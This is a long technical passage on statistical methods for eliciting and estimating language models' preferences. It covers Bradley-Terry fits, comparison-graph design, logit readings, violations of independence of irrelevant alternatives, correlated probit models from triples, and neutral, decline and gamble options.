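When the condition fails, some fitted probabilities equal 0 or 1. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use graph theory to analyse such data even though some estimates don't exist. Another common remedy is to add a penalty for large utilities, which always produces finite estimates. But the penalty can then determine the estimated gap between options. If one option wins all 20 choices against another, a standard squared penalty gives a utility gap of about 2.6 with a weight of 1, 4.5 with a weight of 0.1, and 6.4 with a weight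 of 0.01. Evaluators who report such a gap should also report the penalty.

### How errors add up along a chain

A chain has the fewest pairs possible, but the evaluator has to add up several uncertain gaps to compare its ends. For example, six options might be spaced 1 utility unit apart, with each neighboring pair compared 20 times. If the better option in a pair wins with probability *p*, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(20*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.50 when *p* is 0.73. The total gap from top to bottom is 5, and because the five errors are independent, its standard error is 0.50 × √5, or about 1.13.

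Asking about the end pair directly seems simpler, but often gives no estimate at all:

| Utility gap | How often the better option wins | Standard error from 20 repeats | Chance of 20 identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.45 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.69 | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.05 | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.74 | 87% |

The standard errors come from a large-sample formula. The last one, for a gap of 5, means little because most sets of 20 answers at that gap give no finite estimate, and the evaluator usually learns only that the gap is large. The chain gives a finite estimate about 99% of the time because each of its pairs is close enough for the weaker option to win occasionally.

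The chain used 100 questions. If the evaluator had asked all 100 about the end pair, there would still be about a 51% chance of getting 100 identical answers. The chain measures the distance better because it breaks that distance into steps where the model's answers vary. But this assumes that the steps add up, which a chain can't check. It also helps that this chain follows the model's ranking, which an evaluator normally doesn't know in advance. A chain in a different order would include larger gaps, and some of its pairs might get the same answer every time.

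### The shape of the comparison graph

Adding routes between options reduces the error. The next table gives the standard error of the least certain utility gap between any two options, for different graphs with the same total number of questions. It assumes the questions are spread evenly over the compared pairs and the options have nearly equal utilities, so only the shape of the graph affects the error.

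| Comparison graph | 6 options, 100 questions | 100 options, 9,900 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Two groups joined by one pair | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Ring | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| Star | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Every pair | 0.45 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the two groups are equal in size and every pair within each group is compared. An evaluator might produce such a graph by comparing tasks with tasks and world events with world events, then comparing one task with one event to link the two groups. With 100 options, only about 4 of the 9,900 questions are about that linking pair, yet every comparison between a task and an event depends on it. The evaluator could greatly reduce the error by asking more of the questions about that pair.

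Shah and colleagues prove general versions of these differences. With *N* questions and *n* options, the total squared error of the utilities grows like *n*²/*N* for the best graphs, which include a star and the graph that compares every pair. For a chain, a ring or two groups joined by one pair, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as *n*³/*N*. The error depends mainly on the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is low when a bottleneck separates one large part of the graph from another.

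A graph can avoid bottlenecks with few pairs. In an expander, each option is compared with only a few others, but any split of the options into two large groups still leaves many pairs linking them. Shah and colleagues show that such a graph achieves the same *n*²/*N* rate as comparing every pair. They recommend it when the number of questions is limited, because comparing every pair even once takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 questions.

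Their results assume that the utilities stay within a known range. Bong and Rinaldo drop this assumption and weight each compared pair by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model picks the first option. This weight falls as the gap between the two utilities grows, and a question at a gap of 5 gives less than 3% of the information of a question at a gap of 0. If a model would gladly do every task, it will almost never decline, so a star with "decline" at the centre will give little information about how the tasks compare with each other. A task near the middle of the ranking would make a better centre.

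### Where *n* log *n* comes from

In results about ranking *n* options from noisy pairwise comparisons, the number of comparisons needed is often of order *n* log *n*. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) explains why this many are needed when the evaluator picks pairs at random. With fewer pairs, the graph linking the options that were compared may well be disconnected, and then no method can produce a reliable ranking.

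The logarithm arises because random selection misses some options. A random pair includes a given option with probability 2/*n*, so the chance that *m* random pairs all miss it is about e^(−2*m*/*n*). The expected number of missed options is *n* times this, and it falls to one when *m* reaches (*n*/2) ln *n*. For 100 options this is about 230 pairs, compared with the 99 needed to connect the graph if the pairs are chosen deliberately. For the 3,600 tasks in Anthropic's tournament, the threshold is about 14,700 pairs. The tournament was well beyond this, with 90,000 comparisons if every task appeared once in each of the 50 rounds.

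An evaluator who chooses the pairs deliberately can avoid the logarithm for some purposes. Under the rate from Shah and colleagues, the average squared error per option scales as *n*/*N*, so it stays constant if the number of questions grows in proportion to *n*. Estimating every utility accurately takes more questions, because with more options there are more chances for one estimate to be badly wrong.

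Negahban and colleagues need only order *n* log *n* comparisons, using a method that doesn't require a likelihood. The method uses a random walk along the comparison graph, where the walker is more likely to move to an option the more often that option beat the current one. Each option's score is the share of time the walker spends there, so an option scores highly if it beats other options that score highly. In their simulations with 400 options, this method was about as accurate as maximum likelihood.

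### More repeats or more pairs

Negahban and colleagues also show how repeats trade off against new pairs. If each of *n* options is compared with about *d* randomly chosen partners, *k* times each, their bound on the error shrinks like √(log *n* / (*kd*)), so doubling the repeats lowers the bound as much as doubling the partners. This holds only once *d* is at least of order log *n*, since repeats can't connect a disconnected graph. The bound also grows quickly with the range of the utilities, so it is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for deciding how many comparisons to run.

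In small graphs, the trade-off is less even. For the six options with steps of 1, spreading the 100 questions across all 15 pairs instead of just the chain lowers the standard error of the end-to-end gap from 1.13 to about 0.97. The evaluator also no longer needs to know the order of the options, and can use the loops between pairs to check whether the gaps add up. But each pair gets only six or seven repeats, and many pairs are lopsided, so the chance that the answers violate Ford's condition rises from about 1% to about 8%.

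Sparse graphs depend heavily on repeats. If the evaluator asks about each of the chain's five pairs only five times, as many repeats as Hung used, each pair has about a 21% chance of producing five identical answers. The chain gives finite estimates only if every pair produces mixed answers, which happens about 31% of the time.

Repeats are also the only way to learn how often a model picks one option over another without relying on a model of the noise. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many answers are needed to detect that a frequency differs from 50%. If it differs by δ, about 2.63/δ² answers give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lee studies people's judgements of AI outputs, but the calculation applies to any independent two-way choices:

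| True frequency | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,052 |

If a model chooses one option over another 70% of the time, fifteen answers are usually enough to identify the option it favors. Showing that the model isn't indifferent is a stricter aim and takes over four times as many. When two options are close, it is often better to report a near-tie and use the remaining questions on other pairs.

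### Reading the probabilities directly

For some models, an evaluator can measure this preference without repeating the question. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token it could produce next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to them. If the model has to answer with a single letter, the probabilities of "A" and "B" are the choice frequencies that repeated sampling would approach.

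*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that token sampling follows a random utility model. At temperature τ, a setting that controls how random the output is, the probability of token *i* is proportional to e^(*u*(*i*)/τ), where *u*(*i*) is the token's logit. Sampling this way is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise, scaled by τ, to every logit and picking the token with the highest total. For a choice between "A" and "B", the probabilities have the same form as in the Bradley-Terry model, where the utility gap is the difference between the two logits divided by τ.

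This equivalence covers a single question. An evaluator can add up utility gaps along a chain of options if each option has the same utility in every pair, but the equivalence doesn't guarantee this. Buchanan and Foster treat that consistency as something to test.

In one study, researchers asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, by answering with one letter. For seven models with public weights, they read the logits from a single run of the network per question. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they instead repeated each question 20 to 50 times. They also asked every question with the labels swapped and took half the difference between the two logit gaps, which removes any constant advantage for the option listed first.

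A single reading of the logits is especially useful for lopsided pairs. An evaluator would need about 15,000 sampled answers to measure a gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.1. The logits give the gap with no sampling error, even when 20 sampled answers would all have been the same. An evaluator can therefore offer two distant options directly and compare the measured gap with the sum of the gaps along a chain of options between them.

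The model may put some probability on tokens that are not valid answers, and in this experiment Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on them. The same letter can also correspond to several tokens, with or without a leading space, so Buchanan and Foster added the probabilities of those tokens.

An exact probability also applies only to one wording of the question. For each model, Buchanan and Foster estimated how much the logit gap grows when one portfolio improves by the equivalent of one percentage point of expected return. For Qwen3-8B, this estimate was 0.31 with the main prompt but 0.19 with a more neutral one. Because the probabilities were exact, sampling noise can't explain the difference.

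The same number varied about forty-fold between models, from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. If one portfolio were better than another by the equivalent of two percentage points, Gemma would pick it about 95% of the time and Llama about 52%. This could mean that Gemma cares more about returns or that Llama's choices are noisier. The choices can't distinguish these explanations because choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of utility to noise. An evaluator can compare utility gaps within one model, but a gap of 2 in one model and 1 in another doesn't show that the first model cares twice as much.

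Single-token answers also leave out any reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before answering, all four chose more consistently. But if a model reasons first, the probability of its final letter depends on the reasoning it has just written. The evaluator therefore needs repeats again, sampling the reasoning many times and averaging the results to estimate the overall choice frequency.

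At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the token with the highest logit. A logit gap of 0.1 then produces the same answers as a gap of 10, so the evaluator learns which of the two options the model prefers but not how strongly. If only sampled answers are available, the evaluator should therefore use a positive temperature. For single-token answers, raising the temperature can also help when the model strongly prefers one option. At a temperature of 2, a gap of 5 has the same effect as a gap of 2.5 at a temperature of 1, and the chance of 20 identical answers falls from 87% to about 21%. The evaluator then doubles the estimated gap to correct for the higher temperature. This works only if the model's provider allows the setting, and it also makes invalid answers more likely.

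If the model always gives the same answer to a repeated question and the evaluator can't see its logits, *n* − 1 pairs are no longer enough to rank all *n* options, and a fixed suite again needs every pair.

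## What menus of three or more show that pairs cannot

Bradley-Terry assumes that the noise in different options is unrelated, which can be badly wrong if a model switches between rankings. Suppose the options are explaining a concept (A), troubleshooting a fault (B) and sorting a list (C). A "switching" model ranks them ABC in half of its answers and CBA in the other half. A "random" model picks one of the six possible rankings each time, with equal probability. Both models choose each option in a pair half the time, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from pairs alone, however often the pairs are repeated.

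Offering all three options distinguishes the two models. B is in the middle of both rankings, ABC and CBA, so the switching model never picks it, while the random model picks it a third of the time. A few repeats are enough to tell them apart, because the random model would go eight trials without picking B only about 4% of the time.

### Mixtures of rankings

A mixture is a set of rankings together with the share of answers that follow each one. With three options, the evaluator can work out the whole mixture from the three pairs and the full menu. For example:

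P(ABC) = P(B over C) − P(B from {A, B, C})

B beats C under the rankings ABC, BAC and BCA. The model picks B from the full menu under BAC and BCA, so the share of ABC is the rate at which it picks B over C minus the rate at which it picks B from the full menu. This is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the switching model and 0.5 − 1/3 = 1/6 for the random model. Swapping the letters gives the shares of the other five rankings.

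*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) explains that economists interpret a mixture as either one person whose preferences vary with something the observer doesn't see or a population of people with different preferences. A language model's preferences can also vary in ways that an evaluator may not see, because changing the prompt can change the ranking. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), models chose between tasks under seven personas, including the default assistant and an "evil" one. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. This is far from a complete reversal, so pooling the two personas' answers would not split the choices evenly on every pair. But it would bring the combined choices closer to 50–50 on pairs where the personas disagreed, and an evaluator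 could mistake two firm preferences for indifference.

More sophisticated statistics would not correct this mistake. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that two-way choices from anonymous respondents can't distinguish lasting differences between respondents from a lack of preference that the forced choice hides. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that training a language model on human preferences requires three-way comparisons when the people making the comparisons belong to groups that the data doesn't identify.

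If the evaluator knows what changes the ranking, labelling each answer with that cause is simpler than using larger menus. If the switching model follows ABC under one prompt and CBA under another, analysing the pairs separately for each prompt gives both rankings. Even partial labels can help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which also concerns human annotators, finds substantial improvements from minimal information about them. Menus of three are most useful when the evaluator can't observe why the ranking varies.

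### The red bus and the blue bus

Evaluators often fit Bradley-Terry to pairs and then use it to predict choices from larger menus. The natural extension gives option *x* on menu *M* the probability

P(*x* from *M*) = e^*u*(*x*) / (the sum of e^*u*(*y*) over every option *y* on *M*)

The sum is the same for every option on the menu, so it cancels in the ratio P(A)/P(B). The ratio therefore doesn't depend on the other options. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

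Gérard Debreu gave the classic counterexample to IIA in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers replaced the recordings with buses. Suppose a commuter chooses between a car and a red bus, and takes each half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, and the commuter has no reason to prefer either colour, so the car's share falls from a half to a third, and each bus also gets a third. But a commuter who cares only about car versus bus would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

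The same error can distort an estimate of how often a model would decline. Suppose all fifteen pairs of the five tasks and "decline" split evenly. Bradley-Terry gives the six options equal utilities and predicts that the model will decline one time in six when offered all of them. But the pairs are also consistent with very different behaviour:

- If "decline" ranks above every task half the time and below every task the other half, with the tasks in random order, the model declines 50% of the time.
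- If two or three tasks always rank above "decline", with both numbers equally common and the tasks again in random order, the model never declines.

Mixing these two patterns gives every rate in between. The evaluator can find the actual rate by offering the full menu.

People are known to violate IIA. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists three kinds of added option that change how often people choose the existing options relative to one another: a near-duplicate, a similar option, and a decoy that is plainly worse than an existing option. Theory alone doesn't determine whether language models satisfy IIA. Sampling a single token satisfies it if the logits stay the same, but adding an option changes the prompt, which may change the logits of the other answers.

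Evidence about near-copies comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between related models were more lopsided than the models' Bradley-Terry scores predicted. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for versions of one model, 1.26 times for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same lab. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their noise, which cancels when they are compared, so small differences between them decide more of the votes.

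Pairs can therefore show that Bradley-Terry is wrong, but Bakshi and colleagues needed outside information to say where. They classified the models by lab, generation and version before looking at any votes. They also had language models judge menus of three answers. When they pooled the choices over prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the option it resembled, as in the bus example. The shift in log-odds was 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even split into about 52.5 to 47.5, so assuming IIA caused only a small practical error here. The shift was smaller still within a single prompt, and clear for only two of the four judges. This suggests that part of the pooled effect came from mixing prompts on which different families of models did well.

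### Estimating correlations from triples

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a random utility model that doesn't assume IIA. It is called the correlated probit model, and it extends Thurstone's model by letting utilities rise and fall together:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*) − 2σ(*x*, *y*)))

The new term σ(*x*, *y*) is the covariance of the two utilities. When it is positive, the utilities share some of their noise, and the better option wins more often.

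Pairs provably can't identify this model. For any three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances produce exactly the same set of pairwise choice frequencies. The clearest case is equal averages, where every pair splits evenly whatever the covariances are. In other cases, adjusting the noise in each comparison can offset a small change in the averages. With six options, the model has 19 free parameters, but there are only 15 pairs.

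Fitting software will return estimates even when the data cannot determine them. In simulations by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, fitting a probit model to pairs produced correlations between utilities that were unrelated, and the estimates could depend on the starting values.

A menu of three supplies the missing information. Suppose the car and the two buses have equal average utilities and equal variances, and only the buses are correlated, with correlation ρ. All three pairs split 50–50 for any ρ, but the car's share of choices from the full menu is

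1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

Each value of the correlation ρ gives a different share, so the evaluator can infer ρ from the share. The last column below gives the number of answers needed for a 90% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the share isn't one third.

| Correlation between the buses | Car's share | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | – |
| 0.5 | 38% | 900 |
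| 0.9 | 45% | 180 |
| 1 | 50% | 90 |

The general proof for three options is geometric. Only differences between utilities affect choices, so a point on a plane can represent each draw of the three utilities. Each possible tie is a line, and the three lines cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The pair frequencies give each line's distance from the centre of the distribution in standard deviations. The probabilities of the slices determine the angles between the lines. Together, the distances and angles fix the averages and covariances, apart from an arbitrary constant and scale.

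With more options, the evaluator can fit the triples separately and join them together. Two triples that share a pair, such as {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, must give the same noise level for the comparison of A and B, which puts them on the same scale. The evaluator doesn't need to offer every triple. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give a design that uses fewer than *n*² of them and keeps the chains between pairs short, so that errors don't build up. For 100 options, it needs at most 9,800 of the 161,700 triples. The number can't be much smaller, because every two options have to appear together often enough. Each triple contains three pairs, so covering all 4,950 pairs just once takes at least 1,650 triples. With six options there are only 20 triples, so the evaluator can offer them all.

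Their guarantee also requires every order of any three options to occur with probability at least γ. Apart from logarithms, the number of answers in their bound grows like *n*², where *n* is the number of options, and like 1/γ^24. Three options have six possible orders, so γ can't exceed 1/6, and the γ factor alone is over 10^18. An evaluator can use the bound to see how the number of answers grows with the number of options, but not to decide how many questions to ask.

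Small differences in choice frequencies can still take many answers to detect. In the earlier example of explaining, troubleshooting and sorting, a set of utilities with equal variances and one with unequal variances gave the same pair frequencies. When offered all three tasks, a model would pick sorting 4.7% of the time if the variances were equal and 6.5% if they were unequal. An evaluator would need over 1,000 answers to detect that difference reliably.

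Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested their method on people's rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, not on language models' preferences. For each person, they took six options, gave the statistical model the person's ranking of four, and had it predict which of the other two the person preferred. A probit model fitted to triples was usually one to five percentage points more accurate than one fitted to pairs. But it barely improved on the logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger menus. Its largest gain over logit was on one of the sushi datasets, where median accuracy rose from 66% to 68%, and the two were about equal on most of the others.

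They attribute this to strong average preferences in the data, which the logit model already captures. In a simulation with equal average preferences and random correlations, the logit model did no better than chance, while the probit model fitted to triples was right 67% of the time. Correlations can also matter for decisions even when they add little accuracy. When the models were used to choose two kinds of sushi that would satisfy as many people as possible, the logit model selected fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. The probit model selected tuna and sea urchin, which divided opinion but appealed to people who liked tuna less.

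### What remains unknown after every menu

With four or more options, even perfect data from every menu may not identify the mixture. Peter Fishburn gave an example in 1998. Add a fourth task, D, and compare these two mixtures:

- half ABCD and half BADC
- half ABDC and half BACD

Every ranking in both mixtures puts A and B above C and D. If a menu contains both A and B, each is chosen half the time, and if it contains only one of them, that one is always chosen. The only remaining menu is {C, D}, where each option is also chosen half the time. The two mixtures therefore produce the same choice frequencies on all eleven menus, although they have no ranking in common.

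Caradonna and Turansick (2024) explain in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* that the menus show how often A beats B and how often C beats D, but not whether the two preferences are correlated. In an equal mix of the rankings ABCD and BADC, the model prefers C to D exactly when it prefers A to B. In an equal mix of ABDC and BACD, it prefers C to D exactly when it prefers B to A. Both mixes give the same choice frequencies on these menus, as does an equal mix of all four rankings.

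This is a common problem. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) shows that a mixture isn't unique if it contains two rankings that agree on which options form the top group but order both the top group and the rest differently. With four or more options, any mixture that gives every ranking some chance of occurring contains such a pair. A mixture over six options has 719 free shares, but all 57 menus together give only 129 independent frequencies, too few to determine the shares in general.

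One solution is to assume that only certain rankings can occur, but the assumption has to be strong. Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that the fraction of rankings a model can allow while remaining identified quickly approaches zero as the number of options grows. The correlated probit model avoids the problem by assuming that utilities are normally distributed and that every order of three options sometimes occurs. The second assumption excludes Fishburn's mixtures, in which C never ranks above A.

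The evaluator can also improve identification by recording joint choices across menus, as *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) notes. If the same ranking determines the choices from {A, B} and {C, D}, a model that mixes the rankings ABCD and BADC picks either A and C or B and D, while a model that mixes ABDC and BACD picks either A and D or B and C. Asking both questions in one conversation might keep the ranking the same, but the model's first answer could influence its second. Separate conversations with the same persona prompt avoid that influence, but they keep the ranking the same only if the prompt determines it.

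The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes, because mixtures that agree on every menu give the same prediction for any single choice. The differences between them matter only when the evaluator wants to infer one preference from another, such as whether a persona that likes explaining also likes recommending products.

### When triples are worth their cost

An evaluator doesn't need triples to learn which option wins each pair and how often. Triples are also unnecessary if the evaluator can label whatever changes the ranking and analyse each condition separately. If the aim is to predict choices from a particular larger menu, offering that menu is easier and safer than estimating correlations.

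Triples are worth adding when the results must predict choices from many larger menus, or when near-even choices in pairs might come from opposite rankings whose cause the evaluator can't observe. The evaluator should start with a few triples where IIA is most likely to fail, such as two near-copies with an unrelated option, and compare the choices with Bradley-Terry's predictions. About 100 answers per triple will reveal a failure as large as the one in the bus example. If no failure appears, more pairs or more repeats are usually a better use of the remaining questions.

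## Adding options for refusal, indifference and risk

Suppose a model picks "explain a concept" over "troubleshoot a fault" every time. It may be willing to do both tasks, or only explaining, or it may want to avoid both and pick explaining as the less bad of the two. Its preference may be strong, or so weak that it would have answered "no preference" if the question had allowed that. Adding more tasks to the menu doesn't separate these cases, but other kinds of option do:

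| What the forced choice hides | What to add |
|---|---|
| Whether the model would accept either task | "decline" |
| Whether it has any preference between them | "equal" or "it depends" |
| Whether it finds them equally good or can't compare them | a slightly better version of one task |
| How strong its preference is | a gamble between a better task and a worse one |

### Declining a task and declining to choose

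Pairing each task with "decline" shows which tasks the model would accept, but the answer is harder to interpret when "decline" is on a menu with two tasks. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia and found two attractive ones. He bought neither because he couldn't decide between them, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

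A model might do the same when offered explaining, troubleshooting and "decline". If it picks "decline", the evaluator should check what it chooses when each task is paired with "decline" alone. A model that still declines both tasks is rejecting them, whereas one that accepts each task is having trouble choosing between them, which no ranking of the three options can explain.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues included this check in an experiment with headsets, where subjects could pay a small fee to put off a choice. Some menus contained a single headset, so there was nothing to compare. The researchers excluded the 58 people who put off the choice on at least one of these menus, because it was unclear what their deferrals on larger menus meant.

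### What happens when models can give neutral answers

*Mind the Gap* measures how well the values that 24 models endorse in general match their choices in particular situations. To get a "stated" ranking, the researchers asked each model which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, for every pair of 16 values and in five wordings. To get a "revealed" ranking, they gave each model 3,000 moral dilemmas with two possible actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other.

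They ran both parts as forced choices and again with "equal" and "depends" as extra options. With these options available, between 48% and 100% of answers about values in general were neutral, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still usually chose an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers almost every time.

The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings, then measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

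| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher: Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row makes sense if neutral answers remove the comparisons where the model has little or no preference. A forced choice would turn those comparisons into wins and losses, adding noise to the stated ranking.

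The collapse in the third row doesn't show that the models act against their stated values, because excluding neutral answers can leave too little data to rank the values. If a model gave neutral answers on 90% of the 120 pairs of values, only 12 pairs would remain, and linking all 16 values in one ranking takes at least 15. *Mind the Gap* calls the correlation unreliable in this condition and recommends that future work model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

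The wording of the neutral answers also matters. The questions about values combined "it depends" and "I cannot decide" into a single answer. A model might reasonably answer "it depends" because privacy should come before truthfulness in some situations and after it in others. Adding details to the question would resolve that uncertainty, but might not help a model that can't rank the two values even when given all the facts. An evaluator should offer "it depends" and "I cannot decide" separately. Varying the position of the neutral answers would also help, since they always came third and fourth.

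### Indifference and incomparability

"No preference" can mean indifference or incomparability. A model is indifferent between two tasks if it finds them equally good. The tasks are incomparable for it if it neither ranks one above the other nor finds them equally good. Assuming that a model can compare any two options rules out incomparability but allows indifference. The rankings in earlier sections also had no ties, which rules out indifference.

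The small-improvement test tells them apart. Let A be explaining a concept, B troubleshooting a fault, and A+ a slightly better version of A, such as explaining the same concept with good notes supplied. The evaluator offers three menus and allows "no preference" as an answer:

| Menu | If A and B are equally good | If A and B are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | no preference | no preference |
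| {A+, A} | A+ | A+ |
| {A+, B} | A+ | possibly still no preference |

If B is exactly as good as A, anything better than A must also be better than B. If A and B are incomparable, a small improvement to A may not make it better than B. The second menu confirms that the model prefers A+ to A, since otherwise "no preference" on the third menu would not distinguish the two cases. If the model picks B from the third menu, its answers are inconsistent in both cases, because B would then rank above A+, which ranks above A.

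Improving one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability only if the improvement is small. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o a forced choice between a car and $3,000, and it answered "A" whichever option had that label. When they raised the money to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They conclude that GPT-4o was expressing indifference by always answering "A". But an extra $7,000 could also settle a choice between incomparable options, so this example doesn't rule out incomparability. Offering $3,100 would have been a better test.

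An improvement can also be too small. The extra notes might affect a model's choice between two versions of the same task but not its choice between explaining and troubleshooting. The evaluator can increase the improvement in steps and report how large it has to be before the model prefers A+ to B.

This test works much less well with forced choices. Suppose a model picks A over B 50% of the time, A+ over A 94% of the time, and A+ over B only 53% of the time. This pattern fits incomparability, but correlated noise would also produce it, because A and A+ are near-copies. In the correlated probit model from the previous section, these frequencies arise if every option's utility has a variance of 1, the average utility of A+ is 0.1 higher than that of A and B, and the utilities of A and A+ have a correlation of 0.998.

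### How experiments with people separate the two

Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave people separate ways to express indifference and difficulty in choosing. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose every time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each subject and asked for a final choice from it. One subject in four received the headset they chose. If these winners had earlier put off choosing from that menu, it cost them £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

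Someone who is indifferent between two headsets loses nothing by picking either one, so she has no reason to pay for a delay. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked after each pair whether the subject preferred her choice, found both equally good, or had another reason. If she said they were equally good, the researchers would pick one for her at random. A subject who falsely claimed indifference risked getting the headset she liked less.

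About 35% of the people who could put off choosing did so at least once. For 81% of them, a model with incomparable options fitted better than a complete ranking. In this model, a person chooses only when one option beats all the others on the menu. The fit was perfect for 30% of them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn that deferral alone can't prove incomparability. In the first experiment, for example, people could try the headsets before their final choice, so those who deferred might have been paying for information. But deferral was about as common in the second experiment, where people couldn't try the headsets.

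The option to wait also seemed to make choices more consistent. Among people who could wait, 71% made choices without any cycles, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Most of this difference could arise because people who wait make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers subtracted the success rate of random choosers facing the same menus, the figures became 61% and 57%. The effect was clearest among people who scored as indecisive on a questionnaire, of whom 78% were consistent when they could wait and 47% when they couldn't. Those two figures aren't corrected for random choice.

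Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer that is close to a small-improvement test. Subjects could commit to a slightly improved lottery or a slightly improved sum of cash, or they could wait a week and then choose between the original versions. Someone indifferent between the lottery and the cash does better by taking either improvement, so someone who gives up both to keep the choice open has apparently not settled how the lottery and the cash compare.

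Ties also seem to be common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. For 100 people, a ranking that allowed ties fitted at least 70% of their choices, and 83 of those rankings had at least one tie. If models are similar, a forced choice will often rank one option above another when the model is indifferent between them.

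### Whether neutral answers let a model avoid the question

A model might answer "it depends" because the question is sensitive, even though it has a clear preference. This is a serious objection because some models in *Mind the Gap* were almost always neutral. If developers have trained a model to avoid taking sides, its neutral answers may reflect that training more than how it would act.

An evaluator can test for this by presenting the same pair in both formats. If a model answers "equal" but picks explaining in 95% of forced choices, whichever task comes first, it probably isn't indifferent. If its forced choices split evenly or follow the order of the options, the neutral answer is more believable. In either case, the forced choices show what the model tends to do when it has to pick.

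The suite should also include some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a task and a slightly better version of it. A model that answers "equal" to these pairs is probably giving a stock response, so its other neutral answers deserve little weight. Gerasimou similarly excluded three people who chose everything on every menu, because their choices contained no information.

Neutral answers can also have consequences. In Gerasimou's experiment, one menu was drawn for payment, and anyone who had chosen every option on it received one of them at random. An evaluator could similarly assign one of the tasks at random when the model answers "equal". A model that prefers explaining would then risk having to sort a list if it answered "equal". This gives the model a reason to answer accurately only if it cares which task it does, which is part of what the evaluator is trying to find out.

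The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat every neutral answer as indifference, but it doesn't justify removing the neutral option. If every question forced a choice, an evaluator couldn't see where the model would have answered neutrally.

### Measuring strength with gambles

Choice frequencies can show how strongly a model prefers one task to another, but only under an assumption about noise in its choices. Gambles avoid that assumption by using probabilities to compare preferences. The evaluator has the model choose between a middle option for certain and a gamble that gives its best option with probability *p* and its worst option otherwise, then varies *p* to find where the model switches.

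Suppose explaining is the model's favourite task, sorting is its least favourite, and troubleshooting is somewhere in between. Set the utility of explaining to 1 and sorting to 0. If the model values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, the gamble is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

If the model takes the gamble only when *p* is above 0.8, troubleshooting has a utility of 0.8 and is much closer to explaining than to sorting. If the model switches at 0.3, troubleshooting is closer to sorting. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a model that always picks its preferred option would make the same choices between plain tasks in either case.

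This makes gambles useful at a temperature of zero, where repeating a question adds nothing. Gambles also help when the model always picks the same option in a pair, as with the earlier model that always takes $5 over $4 and $1 million over $4. If that model values money in proportion to the amount, it will prefer a gamble between $1 million and $4 to a certain $5 whenever the chance of $1 million is above about one in a million. The gap in utility between $4 and $5 is therefore tiny compared with the gap between $4 and $1 million.

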